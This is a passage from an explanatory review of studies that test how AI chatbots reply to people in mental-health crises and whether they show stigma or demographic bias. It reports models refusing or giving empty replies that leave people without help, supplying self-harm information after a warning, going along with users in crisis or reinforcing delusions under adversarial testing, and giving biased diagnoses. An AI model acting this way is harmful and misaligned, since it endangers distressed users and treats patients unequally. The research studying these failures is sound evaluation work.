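The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, came last with 41.2%, mainly because it often failed to recognise a crisis. The top-scoring models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were GPT-5.6 Terra (76.4%), Claude Fable 5.1 (71.6%) and Gemini 3.7 Flash (68.9%).

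The clinicians' reference replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the rubric. The score shows that a reply can satisfy the rubric, though clinicians who answered without it might not do as well.

The overall scores hide large differences between the seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What a good reply does | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moralisation | Avoids shaming or talking down to the person | 98.2% | 99.2% |
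| Harmlessness | Contains no dangerous suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | Shows empathy without flattery or posing as human | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identification | Recognises the distress and what kind it is | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Resources | Gives correct and suitable routes to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | Offers practical steps that reduce distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Disclaimers | States that it is not a clinician or a substitute for one | 8.3% | 84.6% |

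The models were good at avoiding harmful or preachy replies and much worse at calming people. Several met more than 85% of the compassion criteria but fewer than half of those for de-escalation. The models did only slightly better when the danger was more immediate, scoring 70.0% on average when the user was planning to harm themselves or someone else and 71.9% when they were already acting.

The low figure for disclaimers matters less than it seems. The AI model that drafted the rubrics had instructions to include every dimension, so nearly all the rubrics include a disclaimer item, even when the situation did not call for one. Removing these items raised scores by at most about four points and did not change the ranking.

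Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models were unable to write the missing parts. They showed 22 of the models a reply that had failed an item alongside one that met it. When told the criterion, the models could nearly always pick the reply that met it. Without being told, they usually rated their own incomplete reply as better. When the missing part was resources, 39% of their written justifications defended the omission. The models can therefore apply the clinicians' criteria but don't tend to favour replies that meet them. These results don't establish whether the clinicians' or the models' judgment is better for the person in crisis.

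### The recognition-action gap

Because a model can recognise a crisis but still leave out a step toward help, Rein and colleagues measured how often this happened:

recognition-action gap = recognised conversations that miss at least one resource item / all recognised conversations

A conversation counts as recognised when the final reply meets every identification item. Across all models and repeated runs, 36,337 conversations were recognised, and 12,824 of them missed at least one resource item, a gap of 35.3%. Muse Spark 1.2 had a gap of 15.9%. The invented reply to the student would count towards the gap because it recognises the risk but gives no crisis line.

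This doesn't mean that the models abandoned a third of the people whose crisis they recognised. The researchers took a random sample of 200 conversations from the gap, and an LLM coded them with a partial check by one of the researchers:

| What the chatbot offered | Share of the 200 conversations |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help at any point | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
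| A crisis line or emergency service at any point | 77.0% |
| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

If the chatbot offered no route to help in 5.5% of the gap conversations, that is about 2% of all recognised conversations. In most of the other gap conversations, it gave vague or incomplete guidance, such as suggesting a therapist when the situation called for a crisis line. In 25 of the 120 longer conversations in the sample, the chatbot had offered a route earlier but did not repeat it in the final reply. Whether that should count as a failure is debatable, because the person could still scroll up and find it.

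### Conversations that got no reply

Claude Fable 5's final reply was empty in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where an angry or agitated user's distress escalated, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide. A test that counts refusal as safe would have passed all these empty replies.

The pattern suggests an automatic filter, but the researchers could not tell whether it belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to access the model. People using Claude's own app may not encounter it. The newer Claude Fable 5.1 gave no response in only 1.7% of attempts, which explains its higher overall score. In conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5.1 scored 72.6% and Fable 5 scored 74.9%.

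### How far to trust the scores

DistressBench uses scripted conversations, so it can't show how a chatbot adapts to a user who responds to it. The conversations are all in English. The rubrics assume US crisis services and have no dimension for whether the chatbot asks about suicide, although individual items can require it.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite drafted most of the rubrics from clinicians' notes. The clinicians then reworded 88.5% of the drafted items and added 1,731 of their own, but the model's draft still influenced which kinds of behaviour the rubrics covered.

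Reply length is a more serious problem. Muse Spark 1.2's replies had a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and a longer reply has more chances to meet an item. After a statistical adjustment for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment probably overcorrects, because including a safety plan or a crisis line makes a reply longer. Even so, a student in distress might not read 747 words. Length is less of a problem for the recognition-action gap, which was 36.5% for the shortest quarter of replies and 33.7% for the longest.

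The score is also only weakly linked to clinicians' overall judgment. Replies that clinicians said they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, and replies they would not send met 58.2%. The clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies to send.

Rein and colleagues worked at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. Meta, whose models took the top three places, bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025. The researchers checked whether the Meta model on the judging panel had favoured other Meta models and found no sign of it. A second panel with no Meta judge also ranked Muse Spark 1.2 first. These checks did not cover the choice of what to grade.

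### Tests with simulated users

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test in which a language model plays the person at risk and responds to what the chatbot writes. The test uses 100 invented people and conversations of up to 30 turns. A language model judge then answers mostly yes-or-no questions about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the person to human care, was supportive and kept within the limits of an AI. The test grades only the text of the conversation, so it does not cover crisis pop-ups or transfers to human staff.

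Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared the automatic grades with those of six clinicians. The clinicians read 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, produced with an earlier version of the test. Three clinicians rated each conversation, giving 270 ratings for each ability. In only 1.5% of ratings, they faulted the chatbot for failing to notice possible risk, but in 53.3% they faulted it for failing to ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. In 15.2%, they faulted it for not giving a valid 24-hour crisis service.

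The judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81 on a scale like kappa's, slightly above the 0.77 among the clinicians. But the judge missed 15% to 23% of the behaviour the clinicians considered potentially harmful, depending on which model was used. All six clinicians worked for the same company and had trained together on the rubric, which may have raised their agreement with each other.

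Rein and colleagues cite a later study that used VERA-MH to test ten general-purpose models. The models were best at detecting risk, and none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding people to human care. The scales differ, so these scores can't be compared directly with DistressBench's much higher median of 70.3% for resources. On VERA-MH, one serious omission is enough for the worst rating in that category, while a reply in DistressBench keeps credit for everything else it gets right. In both tests, models detected danger more reliably than they connected people to help, though the size of the shortfall differed.

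### Hints and indirect questions

People in danger often don't say so directly. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested five models on 2,044 single messages from public datasets, including counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The share of harmful replies ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5-nano to 2.79% for Grok-4-fast.

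These averages are reassuring partly because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. The rates were higher for messages about self-harm:

| Model | Harmful replies to messages about self-harm |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | No more than 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.9% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 4.8% |
| Grok-4-fast | 17.5% |

The models generally responded well to open statements of distress. They had more trouble with messages that sounded like factual questions but could come from someone planning to hurt themselves. They often answered these neutrally, even when a model could label the same message as a sign of crisis. This was another failure to act on a recognisable crisis, and it was more dangerous than leaving out a phone number. Some of the worst replies from Grok-4-fast and Llama-4-Scout opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful information.

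The automatic grades are only a rough guide. GPT-4o-mini's grade was within one point of a human expert's 84% of the time, while two experts' grades were within one point of each other 95% of the time. Small differences between the models are therefore unreliable, but Grok-4-fast's rate for self-harm is too far from the others to dismiss.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* describes similar results from the Seattle company mpathic, which tested six models using 300 role plays about suicide. Fifty clinicians designed the role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than subtle signs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. The models did worse in a separate test on eating disorders, where users might present dangerous habits as discipline or fitness. In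 2025, Moore, Grabb and colleagues also reported unsafe answers to veiled suicidal questions.

VERA-MH provides less evidence on this point than its design suggests. Its simulated users are instructed to be more or less open about their thoughts, but clinicians' ratings of their openness matched the instructions only 36.5% of the time.

### Long conversations

A founder of mpathic told Axios that advice tends to get worse over extended conversations. This fits with the decline in invitations to talk that Judd and colleagues found. In DistressBench, models averaged 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer conversations, but this gap may be because the longer conversations were harder or had stricter rubrics. Rein and colleagues tried to trace the decline by having clinicians rate the safety of each reply, but stopped because the clinicians agreed barely more often than chance.

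They also published an annex of 20 longer conversations, each about 40 exchanges, in which testers deliberately tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fail. The testers recorded at least one serious problem in 18 of them. The chatbot went along with the user during a crisis in 15 conversations, encouraged dependence in 10 and reinforced psychosis in 10. A determined tester can therefore usually get this model to fail within about 40 exchanges. The annex can't show how often this happens with ordinary users, whether other models would do better, or when the conversations went wrong.

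The agreement between these tests is worth something because their makers have different interests:

| Source | User's side of the conversation | Interests |
|---|---|---|
| Rein and colleagues | Fixed messages by clinicians | Scale AI serves AI developers and is part-owned by one |
| Judd and colleagues | Clinicians' own wording of set disclosures | Researchers at UL Research Institutes and Sentio University |
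| Arnaiz-Rodriguez | Single messages from public datasets | No conflicts declared; funders include Intel and a bank's foundation |
| Bentley and colleagues | Simulated users | All hold shares in Spring Health, which provides mental health care |
| mpathic, reported by Axios | Role plays designed by clinicians | Leading AI companies pay mpathic for advice |

Spring Health could benefit from a test in which chatbots lose points for not referring people to human care. That doesn't make the criterion wrong, since DistressBench and the clinicians in the OLMo study also looked for such referrals. A company that advises AI developers has a different incentive, which is to find faults it can help fix.

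### False alarms and automatic hotline messages

Most people who mention death, exhaustion or medicines are not about to harm themselves. Suppose 2 in every 1,000 conversations involve a risk of suicide, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 180 and wrongly flag 1,996:

share of alarms that are real = 180 / (180 + 1,996) = 8%

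Tests tend to hide this problem because they include so many people at risk. In VERA-MH, 90 of the 100 simulated people have some level of suicide risk, so more than 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Stamatis and Hull (2026) criticise most safety tests as small simulations whose resemblance to how people really write is unknown. They examined more than 20,000 real conversations with a purpose-built chatbot. They have a competing interest, as Stamatis works at Slingshot AI, which makes mental health chatbots.

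Missing a crisis is still more dangerous than raising a false alarm. Bentley and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 1.2 million people a week express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT, so missing one in ten would mean missing 120,000 people a week. The VERA-MH rubric rates a failure to respond to risk as potentially very harmful and a false alarm as only suboptimal.

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the chatbot responds. If it asks a grieving widow whether she has thought about suicide, she can say no and keep talking about her husband. But she loses support she wanted if it ends the conversation, and she may learn to hide how she feels. Asking is therefore a sensible response to an unclear message, yet the clinicians in Bentley's study found this step missing more often than any other.

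A 2025 comparison of three chatbots suggests that refusing to answer can also do harm. HealthDay's *chatbots do well responding to low and high risk suicide questions* reports that researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. None answered the most dangerous questions directly, but they did not meaningfully distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. Gemini's odds of answering directly were less than a tenth of ChatGPT's. That caution may protect some people, but it can also leave a worried parent or a student nurse without ordinary information.

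An automatic message with a hotline number is easy to add and gives some people what they need, but it is less useful if it replaces the conversation. GPT-4o-mini often apologised to people in crisis, said it could not provide the help they needed, and suggested a professional. Arnaiz-Rodriguez warns that such replies may discourage people from seeking help again. The models also often gave US numbers, although the researchers were testing them from outside the United States. A number that doesn't work can make a desperate person feel that nobody is available to help.

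Even a correct phone number may not be enough, because the student may have called before and waited an hour, or may fear that the call will bring the police. In Bentley's study, raters faulted the chatbot in 11.5% of ratings for not addressing obstacles like these. A better reply would ask what makes it hard to call, suggest a text service or a friend as an alternative, and continue the conversation while the student tries to get help.

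## Stigma and unequal answers

Tests of crisis replies rarely check whether different people who send the same message get the same answer. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his chest has felt tight since the morning and that he has schizophrenia. His diagnosis, race, sex or income may change the reply, for good reasons or bad ones.

| Kind of difference | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stigma | A negative attitude toward people because they have a condition | The chatbot suggests that he is imagining the pain, because he has schizophrenia |
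| Demographic bias | A difference caused by a person's group that nothing in the clinical facts justifies | It tells a White man to call an ambulance and a Black man with the same symptoms to rest |
| Justified clinical difference | A difference that follows from medical facts about the person | It asks which medicines he takes, because some antipsychotic drugs affect the heart's rhythm |

Stigma among clinicians leads to worse care and wrong diagnoses, such as attributing a physical illness to a mental one, according to research cited in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025). It may also lead patients to give up treatment they need, lead author Jared Moore told Stanford University (2025).

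### What therapists' guidelines ask for

Before testing any model, Moore and colleagues read ten documents that guide human therapists, including the American Psychological Association's ethics code, clinical guidelines from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, and treatment manuals that such bodies recommend. They drew 17 features of good care from these documents. A text chatbot cannot provide some of them, such as admitting a client to hospital. Others concern what a therapist says. Therapists should not stigmatise clients, go along with delusions, reinforce hallucinations, or enable suicidal thoughts or mania, and they should challenge a client's thinking when appropriate.

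The researchers based two experiments on these last rules. They also gave the models a summary of the guidelines as an instruction, so that the results would be close to the models' best behaviour. Most of the manuals teach forms of cognitive behavioural therapy, and therapists from other traditions might have produced a different list.

### Measuring stigma with survey questions

The first experiment used short descriptions of invented people, taken from the US National Stigma Studies, a survey of public attitudes. Each person showed signs of schizophrenia, depression or alcohol dependence or, for comparison, had only "daily troubles". The descriptions gave symptoms without naming a diagnosis. In one, John wakes with a heavy feeling that lasts all day, enjoys nothing and has withdrawn from his family. Varying the person's race, gender and education produced 72 descriptions.

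Moore and colleagues put 14 questions about each person to GPT-4o (the November 2024 version), Llama 2 70B, and Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B and 405B). To measure social distance, the wish to keep away from someone, they used several questions about how willing the model would be to work closely with John, live next door to him or have him marry into the family. They also asked how likely he was to be violent.

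GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time overall and 43% of the time for alcohol dependence. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 75% and 79%. Every model except Llama 3.1 8B showed significantly more stigma toward schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than toward depression, and none showed any toward the person with daily troubles. All five models gave an unwilling answer every time they were asked about a person with alcohol dependence marrying into the family. Llama 3.1 405B nearly always rated the person with schizophrenia as likely to be violent.

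Moore told Stanford University, "Bigger models and newer models show as much stigma as older models." The detailed results are more mixed. GPT-4o did significantly better than the largest and smallest Llama 3.1 models, and the largest, 405B, did worse than the 70B. These results support the point that size alone doesn't solve the problem, but they can't show how models released two years later would answer.

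It is also unclear what the answers mean. A question about having someone marry into the family does not apply to a chatbot, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict how a model treats a client. The descriptions also portray people who are currently ill. Someone might hesitate to welcome a son-in-law who is drinking heavily without being prejudiced against everyone with alcohol dependence. The question about violence is better evidence, because predicting violence when the description gives no sign of it is an unsupported factual claim.

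### Replies to delusions and veiled suicidal questions

For the second experiment, a psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, delusions, mania, and obsessions or compulsions. In one message, a person who has just lost their job asks for facts that could help them end their life, without mentioning suicide. In another, a person cannot understand why everyone treats them normally when they "know" they are dead.

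The researchers sent each message both alone and after long stretches of real therapy transcripts. GPT-4o then labeled each reply on a narrow question, such as whether it supplied the dangerous facts. Its labels agreed almost perfectly with those of a clinician and a computer scientist on 100 replies.

| Who replied | Appropriate replies |
|---|---|
| 16 human therapists | 93% |
| GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models, all symptoms | Less than 80% |
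| Most models, suicidal thoughts | About 80% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, delusions | About 45% |
| Five commercial therapy chatbots, all symptoms | About 50% |

The models nearly always responded appropriately to mania. When asked the veiled suicidal question, GPT-4o sometimes expressed sympathy, recommended a professional and then gave the information anyway. Llama 3.1 405B did too, but the smaller Llama models did not. Among the commercial products, Noni, from the therapy platform 7 Cups, and a "Therapist" character on Character.ai also gave the information, while Pi, Serena and a therapist chatbot from OpenAI's GPT Store did not.

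A reply counted as good if it told the person who believed they were dead that they were alive, and none of the general-purpose models did this. That standard is debatable, because a reply that followed clinical guidance by acknowledging the person's fear without accepting the belief would also fail. Noni's reply would fail by either standard, because it referred to "difficult feelings after passing away".

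The test used only two messages per symptom, so the results depend heavily on how each message was worded. Each commercial chatbot answered ten messages, so one reply changes its score by ten percentage points. The comparison with human therapists is still useful because it shows that the task was not unreasonably hard. Moore and colleagues concluded that LLMs should not replace therapists but could help with clinician training and paperwork.

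### Stigma in a model's reasoning

A model can choose an acceptable answer for a bad reason. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), Sankar, Nafar and colleagues had eight models write out their reasoning before answering the survey questions. They also added descriptions of people with borderline personality disorder, eating disorders, bipolar disorder and psychosis. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, and two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

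In one example, a model accepted a woman with depression as a future relative because her illness was treatable. This answer counts as free of stigma, but the reasoning implies that someone with an untreatable illness should be rejected. In another example, a model was willing to have a man with everyday worries marry into the family but advised caution about him.

Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the reasoning using categories of stigma drawn up by two clinical psychologists. The labels included assuming that a person was dangerous or incompetent, wanting to keep them at a distance, and accepting them only if they got treatment. For every model, a larger share of answers had at least mildly stigmatising reasoning than had a stigmatising final choice. When Sankar and colleagues counted only moderate or worse stigma, the gap remained for most models but largely disappeared for the Llama models.

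Telling a model to act as an expert therapist usually improved its final answers but made its reasoning more insensitive. Models in this role often treated ordinary worries as symptoms of illness. Across 42 answers about daily troubles, Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning received 18 stigma labels, while other models' reasoning received 40 to 58. Asking for reasoning also made the final answers less stigmatising, so a therapy chatbot developer who checked only those answers could miss the stigma in the reasoning.

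It is arguable whether all of this is stigma. For eating disorders and bipolar disorder, the most common label was for treating normal behaviour as illness. But the researchers had written those descriptions to portray the disorders, so a clinician might well call the behaviour symptomatic. Considering a stereotype and rejecting it can also be sound reasoning. Sankar and colleagues reply that they never saw a model reject a stereotype as unfounded. They say the models only gave more weight to another consideration, so the stereotype could still be used in the next case.

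The labels are less reliable than the reported agreement suggests. The two psychologists' kappa was 0.75, but it covered only 49 of the 100 passages they rated, because the researchers had removed those with little or no stigma. It therefore measures agreement on how severe the stigma was, not on whether a borderline passage contained any. A model's written reasoning is also an imperfect record of how it reaches its answer, and users may never see it. All the researchers worked at BetterHelp, which sells online therapy with human therapists.

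### Stigmatising words in replies and records

Stigma does more direct damage when it appears in the reply, because someone who asks for help with drinking and reads a word that implies they are a bad person may not ask again. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported in 2025 that more than 35% of LLM answers about alcohol and drug use contained stigmatising language. Instructing the models to avoid such language reduced the share.

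Newer models still differ in how well their wording avoids stigma. *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, published in August 2026, compared answers from GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 to questions about sexually transmitted infections. It found significant differences between the models in avoiding stigma, even though nearly all the answers got top marks for safety.

A model can also pick up stigma from what clinicians have written in a patient's medical records. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested nine models on cases involving four physical conditions. Clinical experts wrote a neutral version of each case, then another with up to 21 stigmatising phrases expressing doubt about the patient's account, blaming the patient for missing treatment or using degrading stereotypes. The stigmatising wording shifted the models' clinical decisions. A doctor's remark from years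 ago could therefore affect a patient's care even if no current clinician shares the attitude.

### Changing one detail at a time

In the survey-style experiments, the invented person's race and gender did not affect the amount of stigma, according to Sankar and colleagues. Other tests do find demographic bias, and most of them use the counterfactual method. Researchers keep the case the same, change one attribute and compare the answers:

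effect of the attribute = share of cases given an answer in version A − share given it in version B

Suppose researchers write 100 cases of headache and send each to a chatbot twice, once about a man and once about a woman. The chatbot gives these answers:

| Does the chatbot recommend a scan? | Cases |
|---|---|
| For both the man and the woman | 50 |
| For neither | 30 |
| Only for the man | 15 |
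| Only for the woman | 5 |

The chatbot recommends a scan for 65% of the men and 55% of the women, a difference of 10 percentage points. Only the 20 cases in which the answer changed help test whether sex affected the recommendation. If sex made no difference, about half of these should favour each sex, and chance alone would produce a split of 15 to 5 or wider, in either direction, only about 4% of the time.

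The researchers should also send the chatbot the same version twice. A chatbot that gives different answers in 20 cases when nothing about the patient has changed is unreliable, but it is biased only if the changes mostly go in the same direction.

Zack and colleagues (2024) applied this method to GPT-4, then a leading model. The model's diagnoses and recommendations changed with the patient's race or gender, and it was less likely to recommend advanced imaging for Black patients, as McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*. Gabriel and colleagues (2024) found that LLM replies to Black people who posted about their mental health showed less empathy than replies to others.

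A much larger study by Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 patient identities. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. The clinical details were identical, and no guideline justified the differences.

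### Eating disorders

McCalla and colleagues applied the method to anorexia nervosa, an eating disorder that clinicians often miss in people who don't fit the stereotype of a thin, affluent White girl. They wrote 1,152 case descriptions that varied the patient's gender, race or ethnicity, age, income, English proficiency and urban or nonurban home. Half described clear anorexia, with severe calorie restriction, marked weight loss and a fear of gaining weight. The other half were ambiguous, such as a patient who had eaten less and lost weight since a stressful event but denied being preoccupied with food.

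They tested two models each from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o), Anthropic (Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4), DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral. The Claude tests took place in February 2026 and the others in October 2025. Each model had to reply with only the most likely diagnosis.

For the clear cases, the models diagnosed anorexia almost every time, whoever the patient was. For the ambiguous cases, they often chose depression instead, and the choice depended on the patient's identity:

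| Patient | Anorexia | Depression |
|---|---|---|
| White | 25.4% | 24.8% |
| Black | 15.6% | 62% |
| Latine (Latino or Latina) | 7.4% | 71% |
| Male | 29.8% | 49.1% |
| Female | 17.5% | 37.4% |
| High income | 27.2% | 40.4% |
| Low income | 20.1% | 46.1% |

Asian patients received a diagnosis of anorexia in 46.4% of cases. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black patients than in White patients, and paying for a more capable model did not reliably prevent this. The effect was weakest in the smaller Llama model and strongest in the larger Mistral model.

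The abstract describes Black patients as more than six times as likely as White patients to receive a diagnosis of depression. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares odds instead of probabilities:

odds ratio = (0.62 / 0.38) / (0.248 / 0.752) = 4.9

Adjusting for the other attributes and for differences between models raises the odds ratio to 6.1. The ratio of the percentages is smaller, as 62% is 2.5 times 24.8%, but this is still a very large difference for cases with identical clinical text.

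White women received no depression diagnoses in 720 answers, while White men received some. The ten models otherwise agreed only moderately, so a count of zero is surprising, and researchers should reproduce it before relying on the exact sizes of these effects.

The test also doesn't show which patients got the wrong diagnosis. Depression may be a better guess than anorexia for someone who has lost their appetite after a stressful event and isn't worried about their weight, so it may be the White patients whom the models served badly. The test does show that the models are inconsistent, since changing only a patient's race should not change whether the same symptoms suggest depression.

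### Childhood obesity

In *Same child, different risk*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked chatbots more directly which of two ten-year-olds was more likely to develop obesity. They described the children as differing in one attribute, with all other conditions equal. In a second version, both children also had the same risk factor, such as too little sleep. The researchers asked every question three times on the public websites of seven chatbots: GPT-5.3 Instant, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Qwen 3.5 Plus.

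In 40 of 42 decisions, the chatbots chose the child from the low-income household as the one at greater risk. Most chatbots also assigned higher risk to Black and Hispanic children than to White children on most topics. Adding a risk factor that both children shared changed 19% of the decisions about income and 52% of those about city and country children. A shared factor should not have changed which child was at greater risk, so many of the answers about where a child lived were probably close to guesses.

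All seven chatbots passed a check for stigmatising or harmful language every time. The check used separate questions about a child with no stated background, but the result shows why polite wording is poor evidence of fair treatment.

### Empathy and reading level

Unequal treatment can also affect how a chatbot explains an illness. In *The Biased Oracle*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 write what a doctor might tell a patient newly diagnosed with obesity, pancreatic cancer, Alzheimer's disease or chronic heart disease. The 156 prompts varied the patient's age, gender, education and geographical group (European, African or Asian).

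One of their measures was the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A speech that averages 15 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores 8.0, or eighth grade. Several US health bodies recommend writing for patients at a sixth-grade level or below. The models' speeches generally fell between grades 9 and 13 across the readability measures.

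The Flesch-Kincaid grade of Claude's answers rose from 6.8 for patients with a high school education or less to 12.1 for those with a medical degree, and GPT-4o's rose from 8.3 to 11.2. Most people would want this difference. But the models also expressed less emotional warmth to patients with medical training, which is harder to defend, because a doctor who learns she has pancreatic cancer may understand the survival figures perfectly and be as frightened as any other patient.

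The patient's illness had the most consistent effect on how warm the chatbots' replies were. On a three-point scale, replies to patients with Alzheimer's disease scored 2.2 to 3.0 for warmth, and replies to those with heart disease scored 1.6 to 2.3. Yao and colleagues treat this difference as a bias, but a disease with no cure may call for more comfort than one that medicines can manage.

Yao and colleagues found no significant differences in empathy by gender or geographical group. This contrasts with Gabriel and colleagues' earlier finding but doesn't overturn it, because Yao and colleagues asked for a doctor's speech rather than a reply to a person's own words, and a test of 156 prompts could miss a modest difference. The grading was also unreliable, since the scores from GPT-4o and Claude agreed poorly and GPT-4o scored its own replies too generously. Minors and older adults appeared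 to receive more warmth than middle-aged patients only when GPT-4o did the grading.

### Language and culture

A chatbot may give a bilingual person different advice in each language. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* describes an experiment that gave models the same account of a depressed friend in English or Chinese. In English, they rated the depression as more severe and were more likely to recommend a therapist. Earlier research found a similar pattern among people.

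Good care adapts to culture in some ways, so a chatbot might reasonably suggest involving the family in one place and a private appointment in another. Its assessment of how ill the friend is should still not depend on the language, because a Chinese speaker who receives a milder assessment may wait longer for treatment. Telling models to answer as an average person living in China moved their answers closer to Chinese cultural values, though the effect varied by model. But we don't expect clinicians in any country to assess depression as an average person would.

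The patient's language skills can affect the diagnosis even when the whole case is written in English. In the eating disorder study, a note that the patient spoke limited English made a diagnosis of anorexia somewhat less likely and one of depression somewhat more likely.

Chinese models show bias too. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, found differences by sex, ethnicity, income and insurance. For example, Qwen suggested that women needed less pain medication and that uninsured patients should transfer elsewhere more often. In the obesity study, the Chinese chatbots tended to choose the urban child as the one at higher risk, while the Western ones tended to choose the rural child. Both could be following real statistics, because the pattern varies between countries. But the question didn't specify a country,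 so a parent could receive an answer that applies to a different one.

### When a condition is more common in one group

Lupus, an immune disease, affects far more women than men. A doctor who sees a woman with joint pain and a rash is right to think of it sooner than for a man, so a chatbot that does the same is not necessarily biased. An invented example shows how much difference sex should make. Suppose a disease affects 9 in 1,000 women and 1 in 1,000 men, and a set of symptoms is 20 times as likely in people who have it. Bayes' rule gives:

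- for a woman, odds of (9 / 991) × 20, or a 15% chance of having the disease
- for a man, odds of (1 / 999) × 20, or a 2% chance

If both patients then have a blood result that is 500 times as likely in people with the disease as in people without it, the chances rise to 99% for the woman and 91% for the man. The difference that made sense on weak evidence has nearly gone, and a chatbot that still dismissed the disease in the man would make a serious mistake. Even before the result, when his chance is 2%, a cheap and safe blood test may be worth offering to him.

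A difference in answers between groups is therefore easier to justify if it matches the real difference in prevalence and shrinks as the evidence about the individual improves. The anorexia results meet the second condition, because the patient's identity stopped mattering when the case was clear. But they fail the first, because the models diagnosed both anorexia and depression more often in men, although both are more common in women.

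Prevalence figures can also mislead. If doctors overlook anorexia in men, those cases will be missing from the statistics, and a model that relies on the statistics will overlook anorexia in men too.

The chatbots' choices in the obesity study partly reflected a real pattern, since obesity in the United States is more common among Black and Hispanic children than among White children. But much of that pattern comes from differences in income, food and access to care, and the question had stated that all other conditions were equal. A better reply would have explained the population figures and added that race alone gives little reason to expect one of these two children to become obese. A parent who asks about their own child needs information about the child's meals and sleep.

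Models can also exaggerate a real difference. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 36,000 case descriptions from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 and compared the patients with US disease statistics. The models had to invent patients with common conditions, according to Flinders University's *New AI models still reproduce racial and gender stereotypes in medicine*. If 60% of real patients with a condition are women, a model that makes 95 of 100 invented patients female is reproducing a stereotype. Both models frequently exaggerated differences in this way, although developers had trained them to reason at length before answering.

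### Whether invented cases exaggerate bias

These tests arguably push models toward bias. McCalla and colleagues put the patient's race in the opening lines, deliberately made half the cases ambiguous and allowed only one diagnosis. A clinician would ask more questions, and a chatbot in ordinary use could list several possibilities. Wang and colleagues asked which of two children was at higher risk, which encourages the chatbot to choose one. The effect sizes probably don't carry over to ordinary conversations.

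The published literature may also overstate how common bias is. Wang and colleagues cite reviews in which 93.7% of studies that looked for gender bias in medical LLMs found it, as did 90.9% of those that looked for racial or ethnic bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 systematic review, also calls such biases pervasive. But these percentages count studies, not affected patients, and studies that find no bias may be harder to publish.

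Tests on real records suggest that the problem isn't only an artefact of invented cases. Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, describes work at UT Southwestern Medical Center that used emergency records from two US hospital systems. The researchers paired patients who had looked equally sick on arrival, only one of whom later got worse, and asked models which to see first. In 221,556 tests, adding a single stigmatising detail moved some of the patients who were about to deteriorate down the queue. The added detail was artificial, but the rest of the record and the deterioration were real.

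Invented cases may also miss some bias. People rarely tell a chatbot their race. They reveal their background through names, spelling, dialect and what they leave out. A test that swaps one word for another leaves these cues unchanged.

### Whether clinicians are any better

Clinicians are biased too, so a chatbot that treated people more equally than the local clinic does could reduce unfairness. The evidence on eating disorders and depression is mixed, because the models repeated some of the biases that McCalla and colleagues describe among clinicians and reversed others.

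| Pattern reported among clinicians | What the ten models did with ambiguous cases |
|---|---|
| They miss anorexia in men | Diagnosed it more often in men |
| They miss anorexia in ethnic minorities | Diagnosed it less often in Black and Latine patients, but more often in Asian patients |
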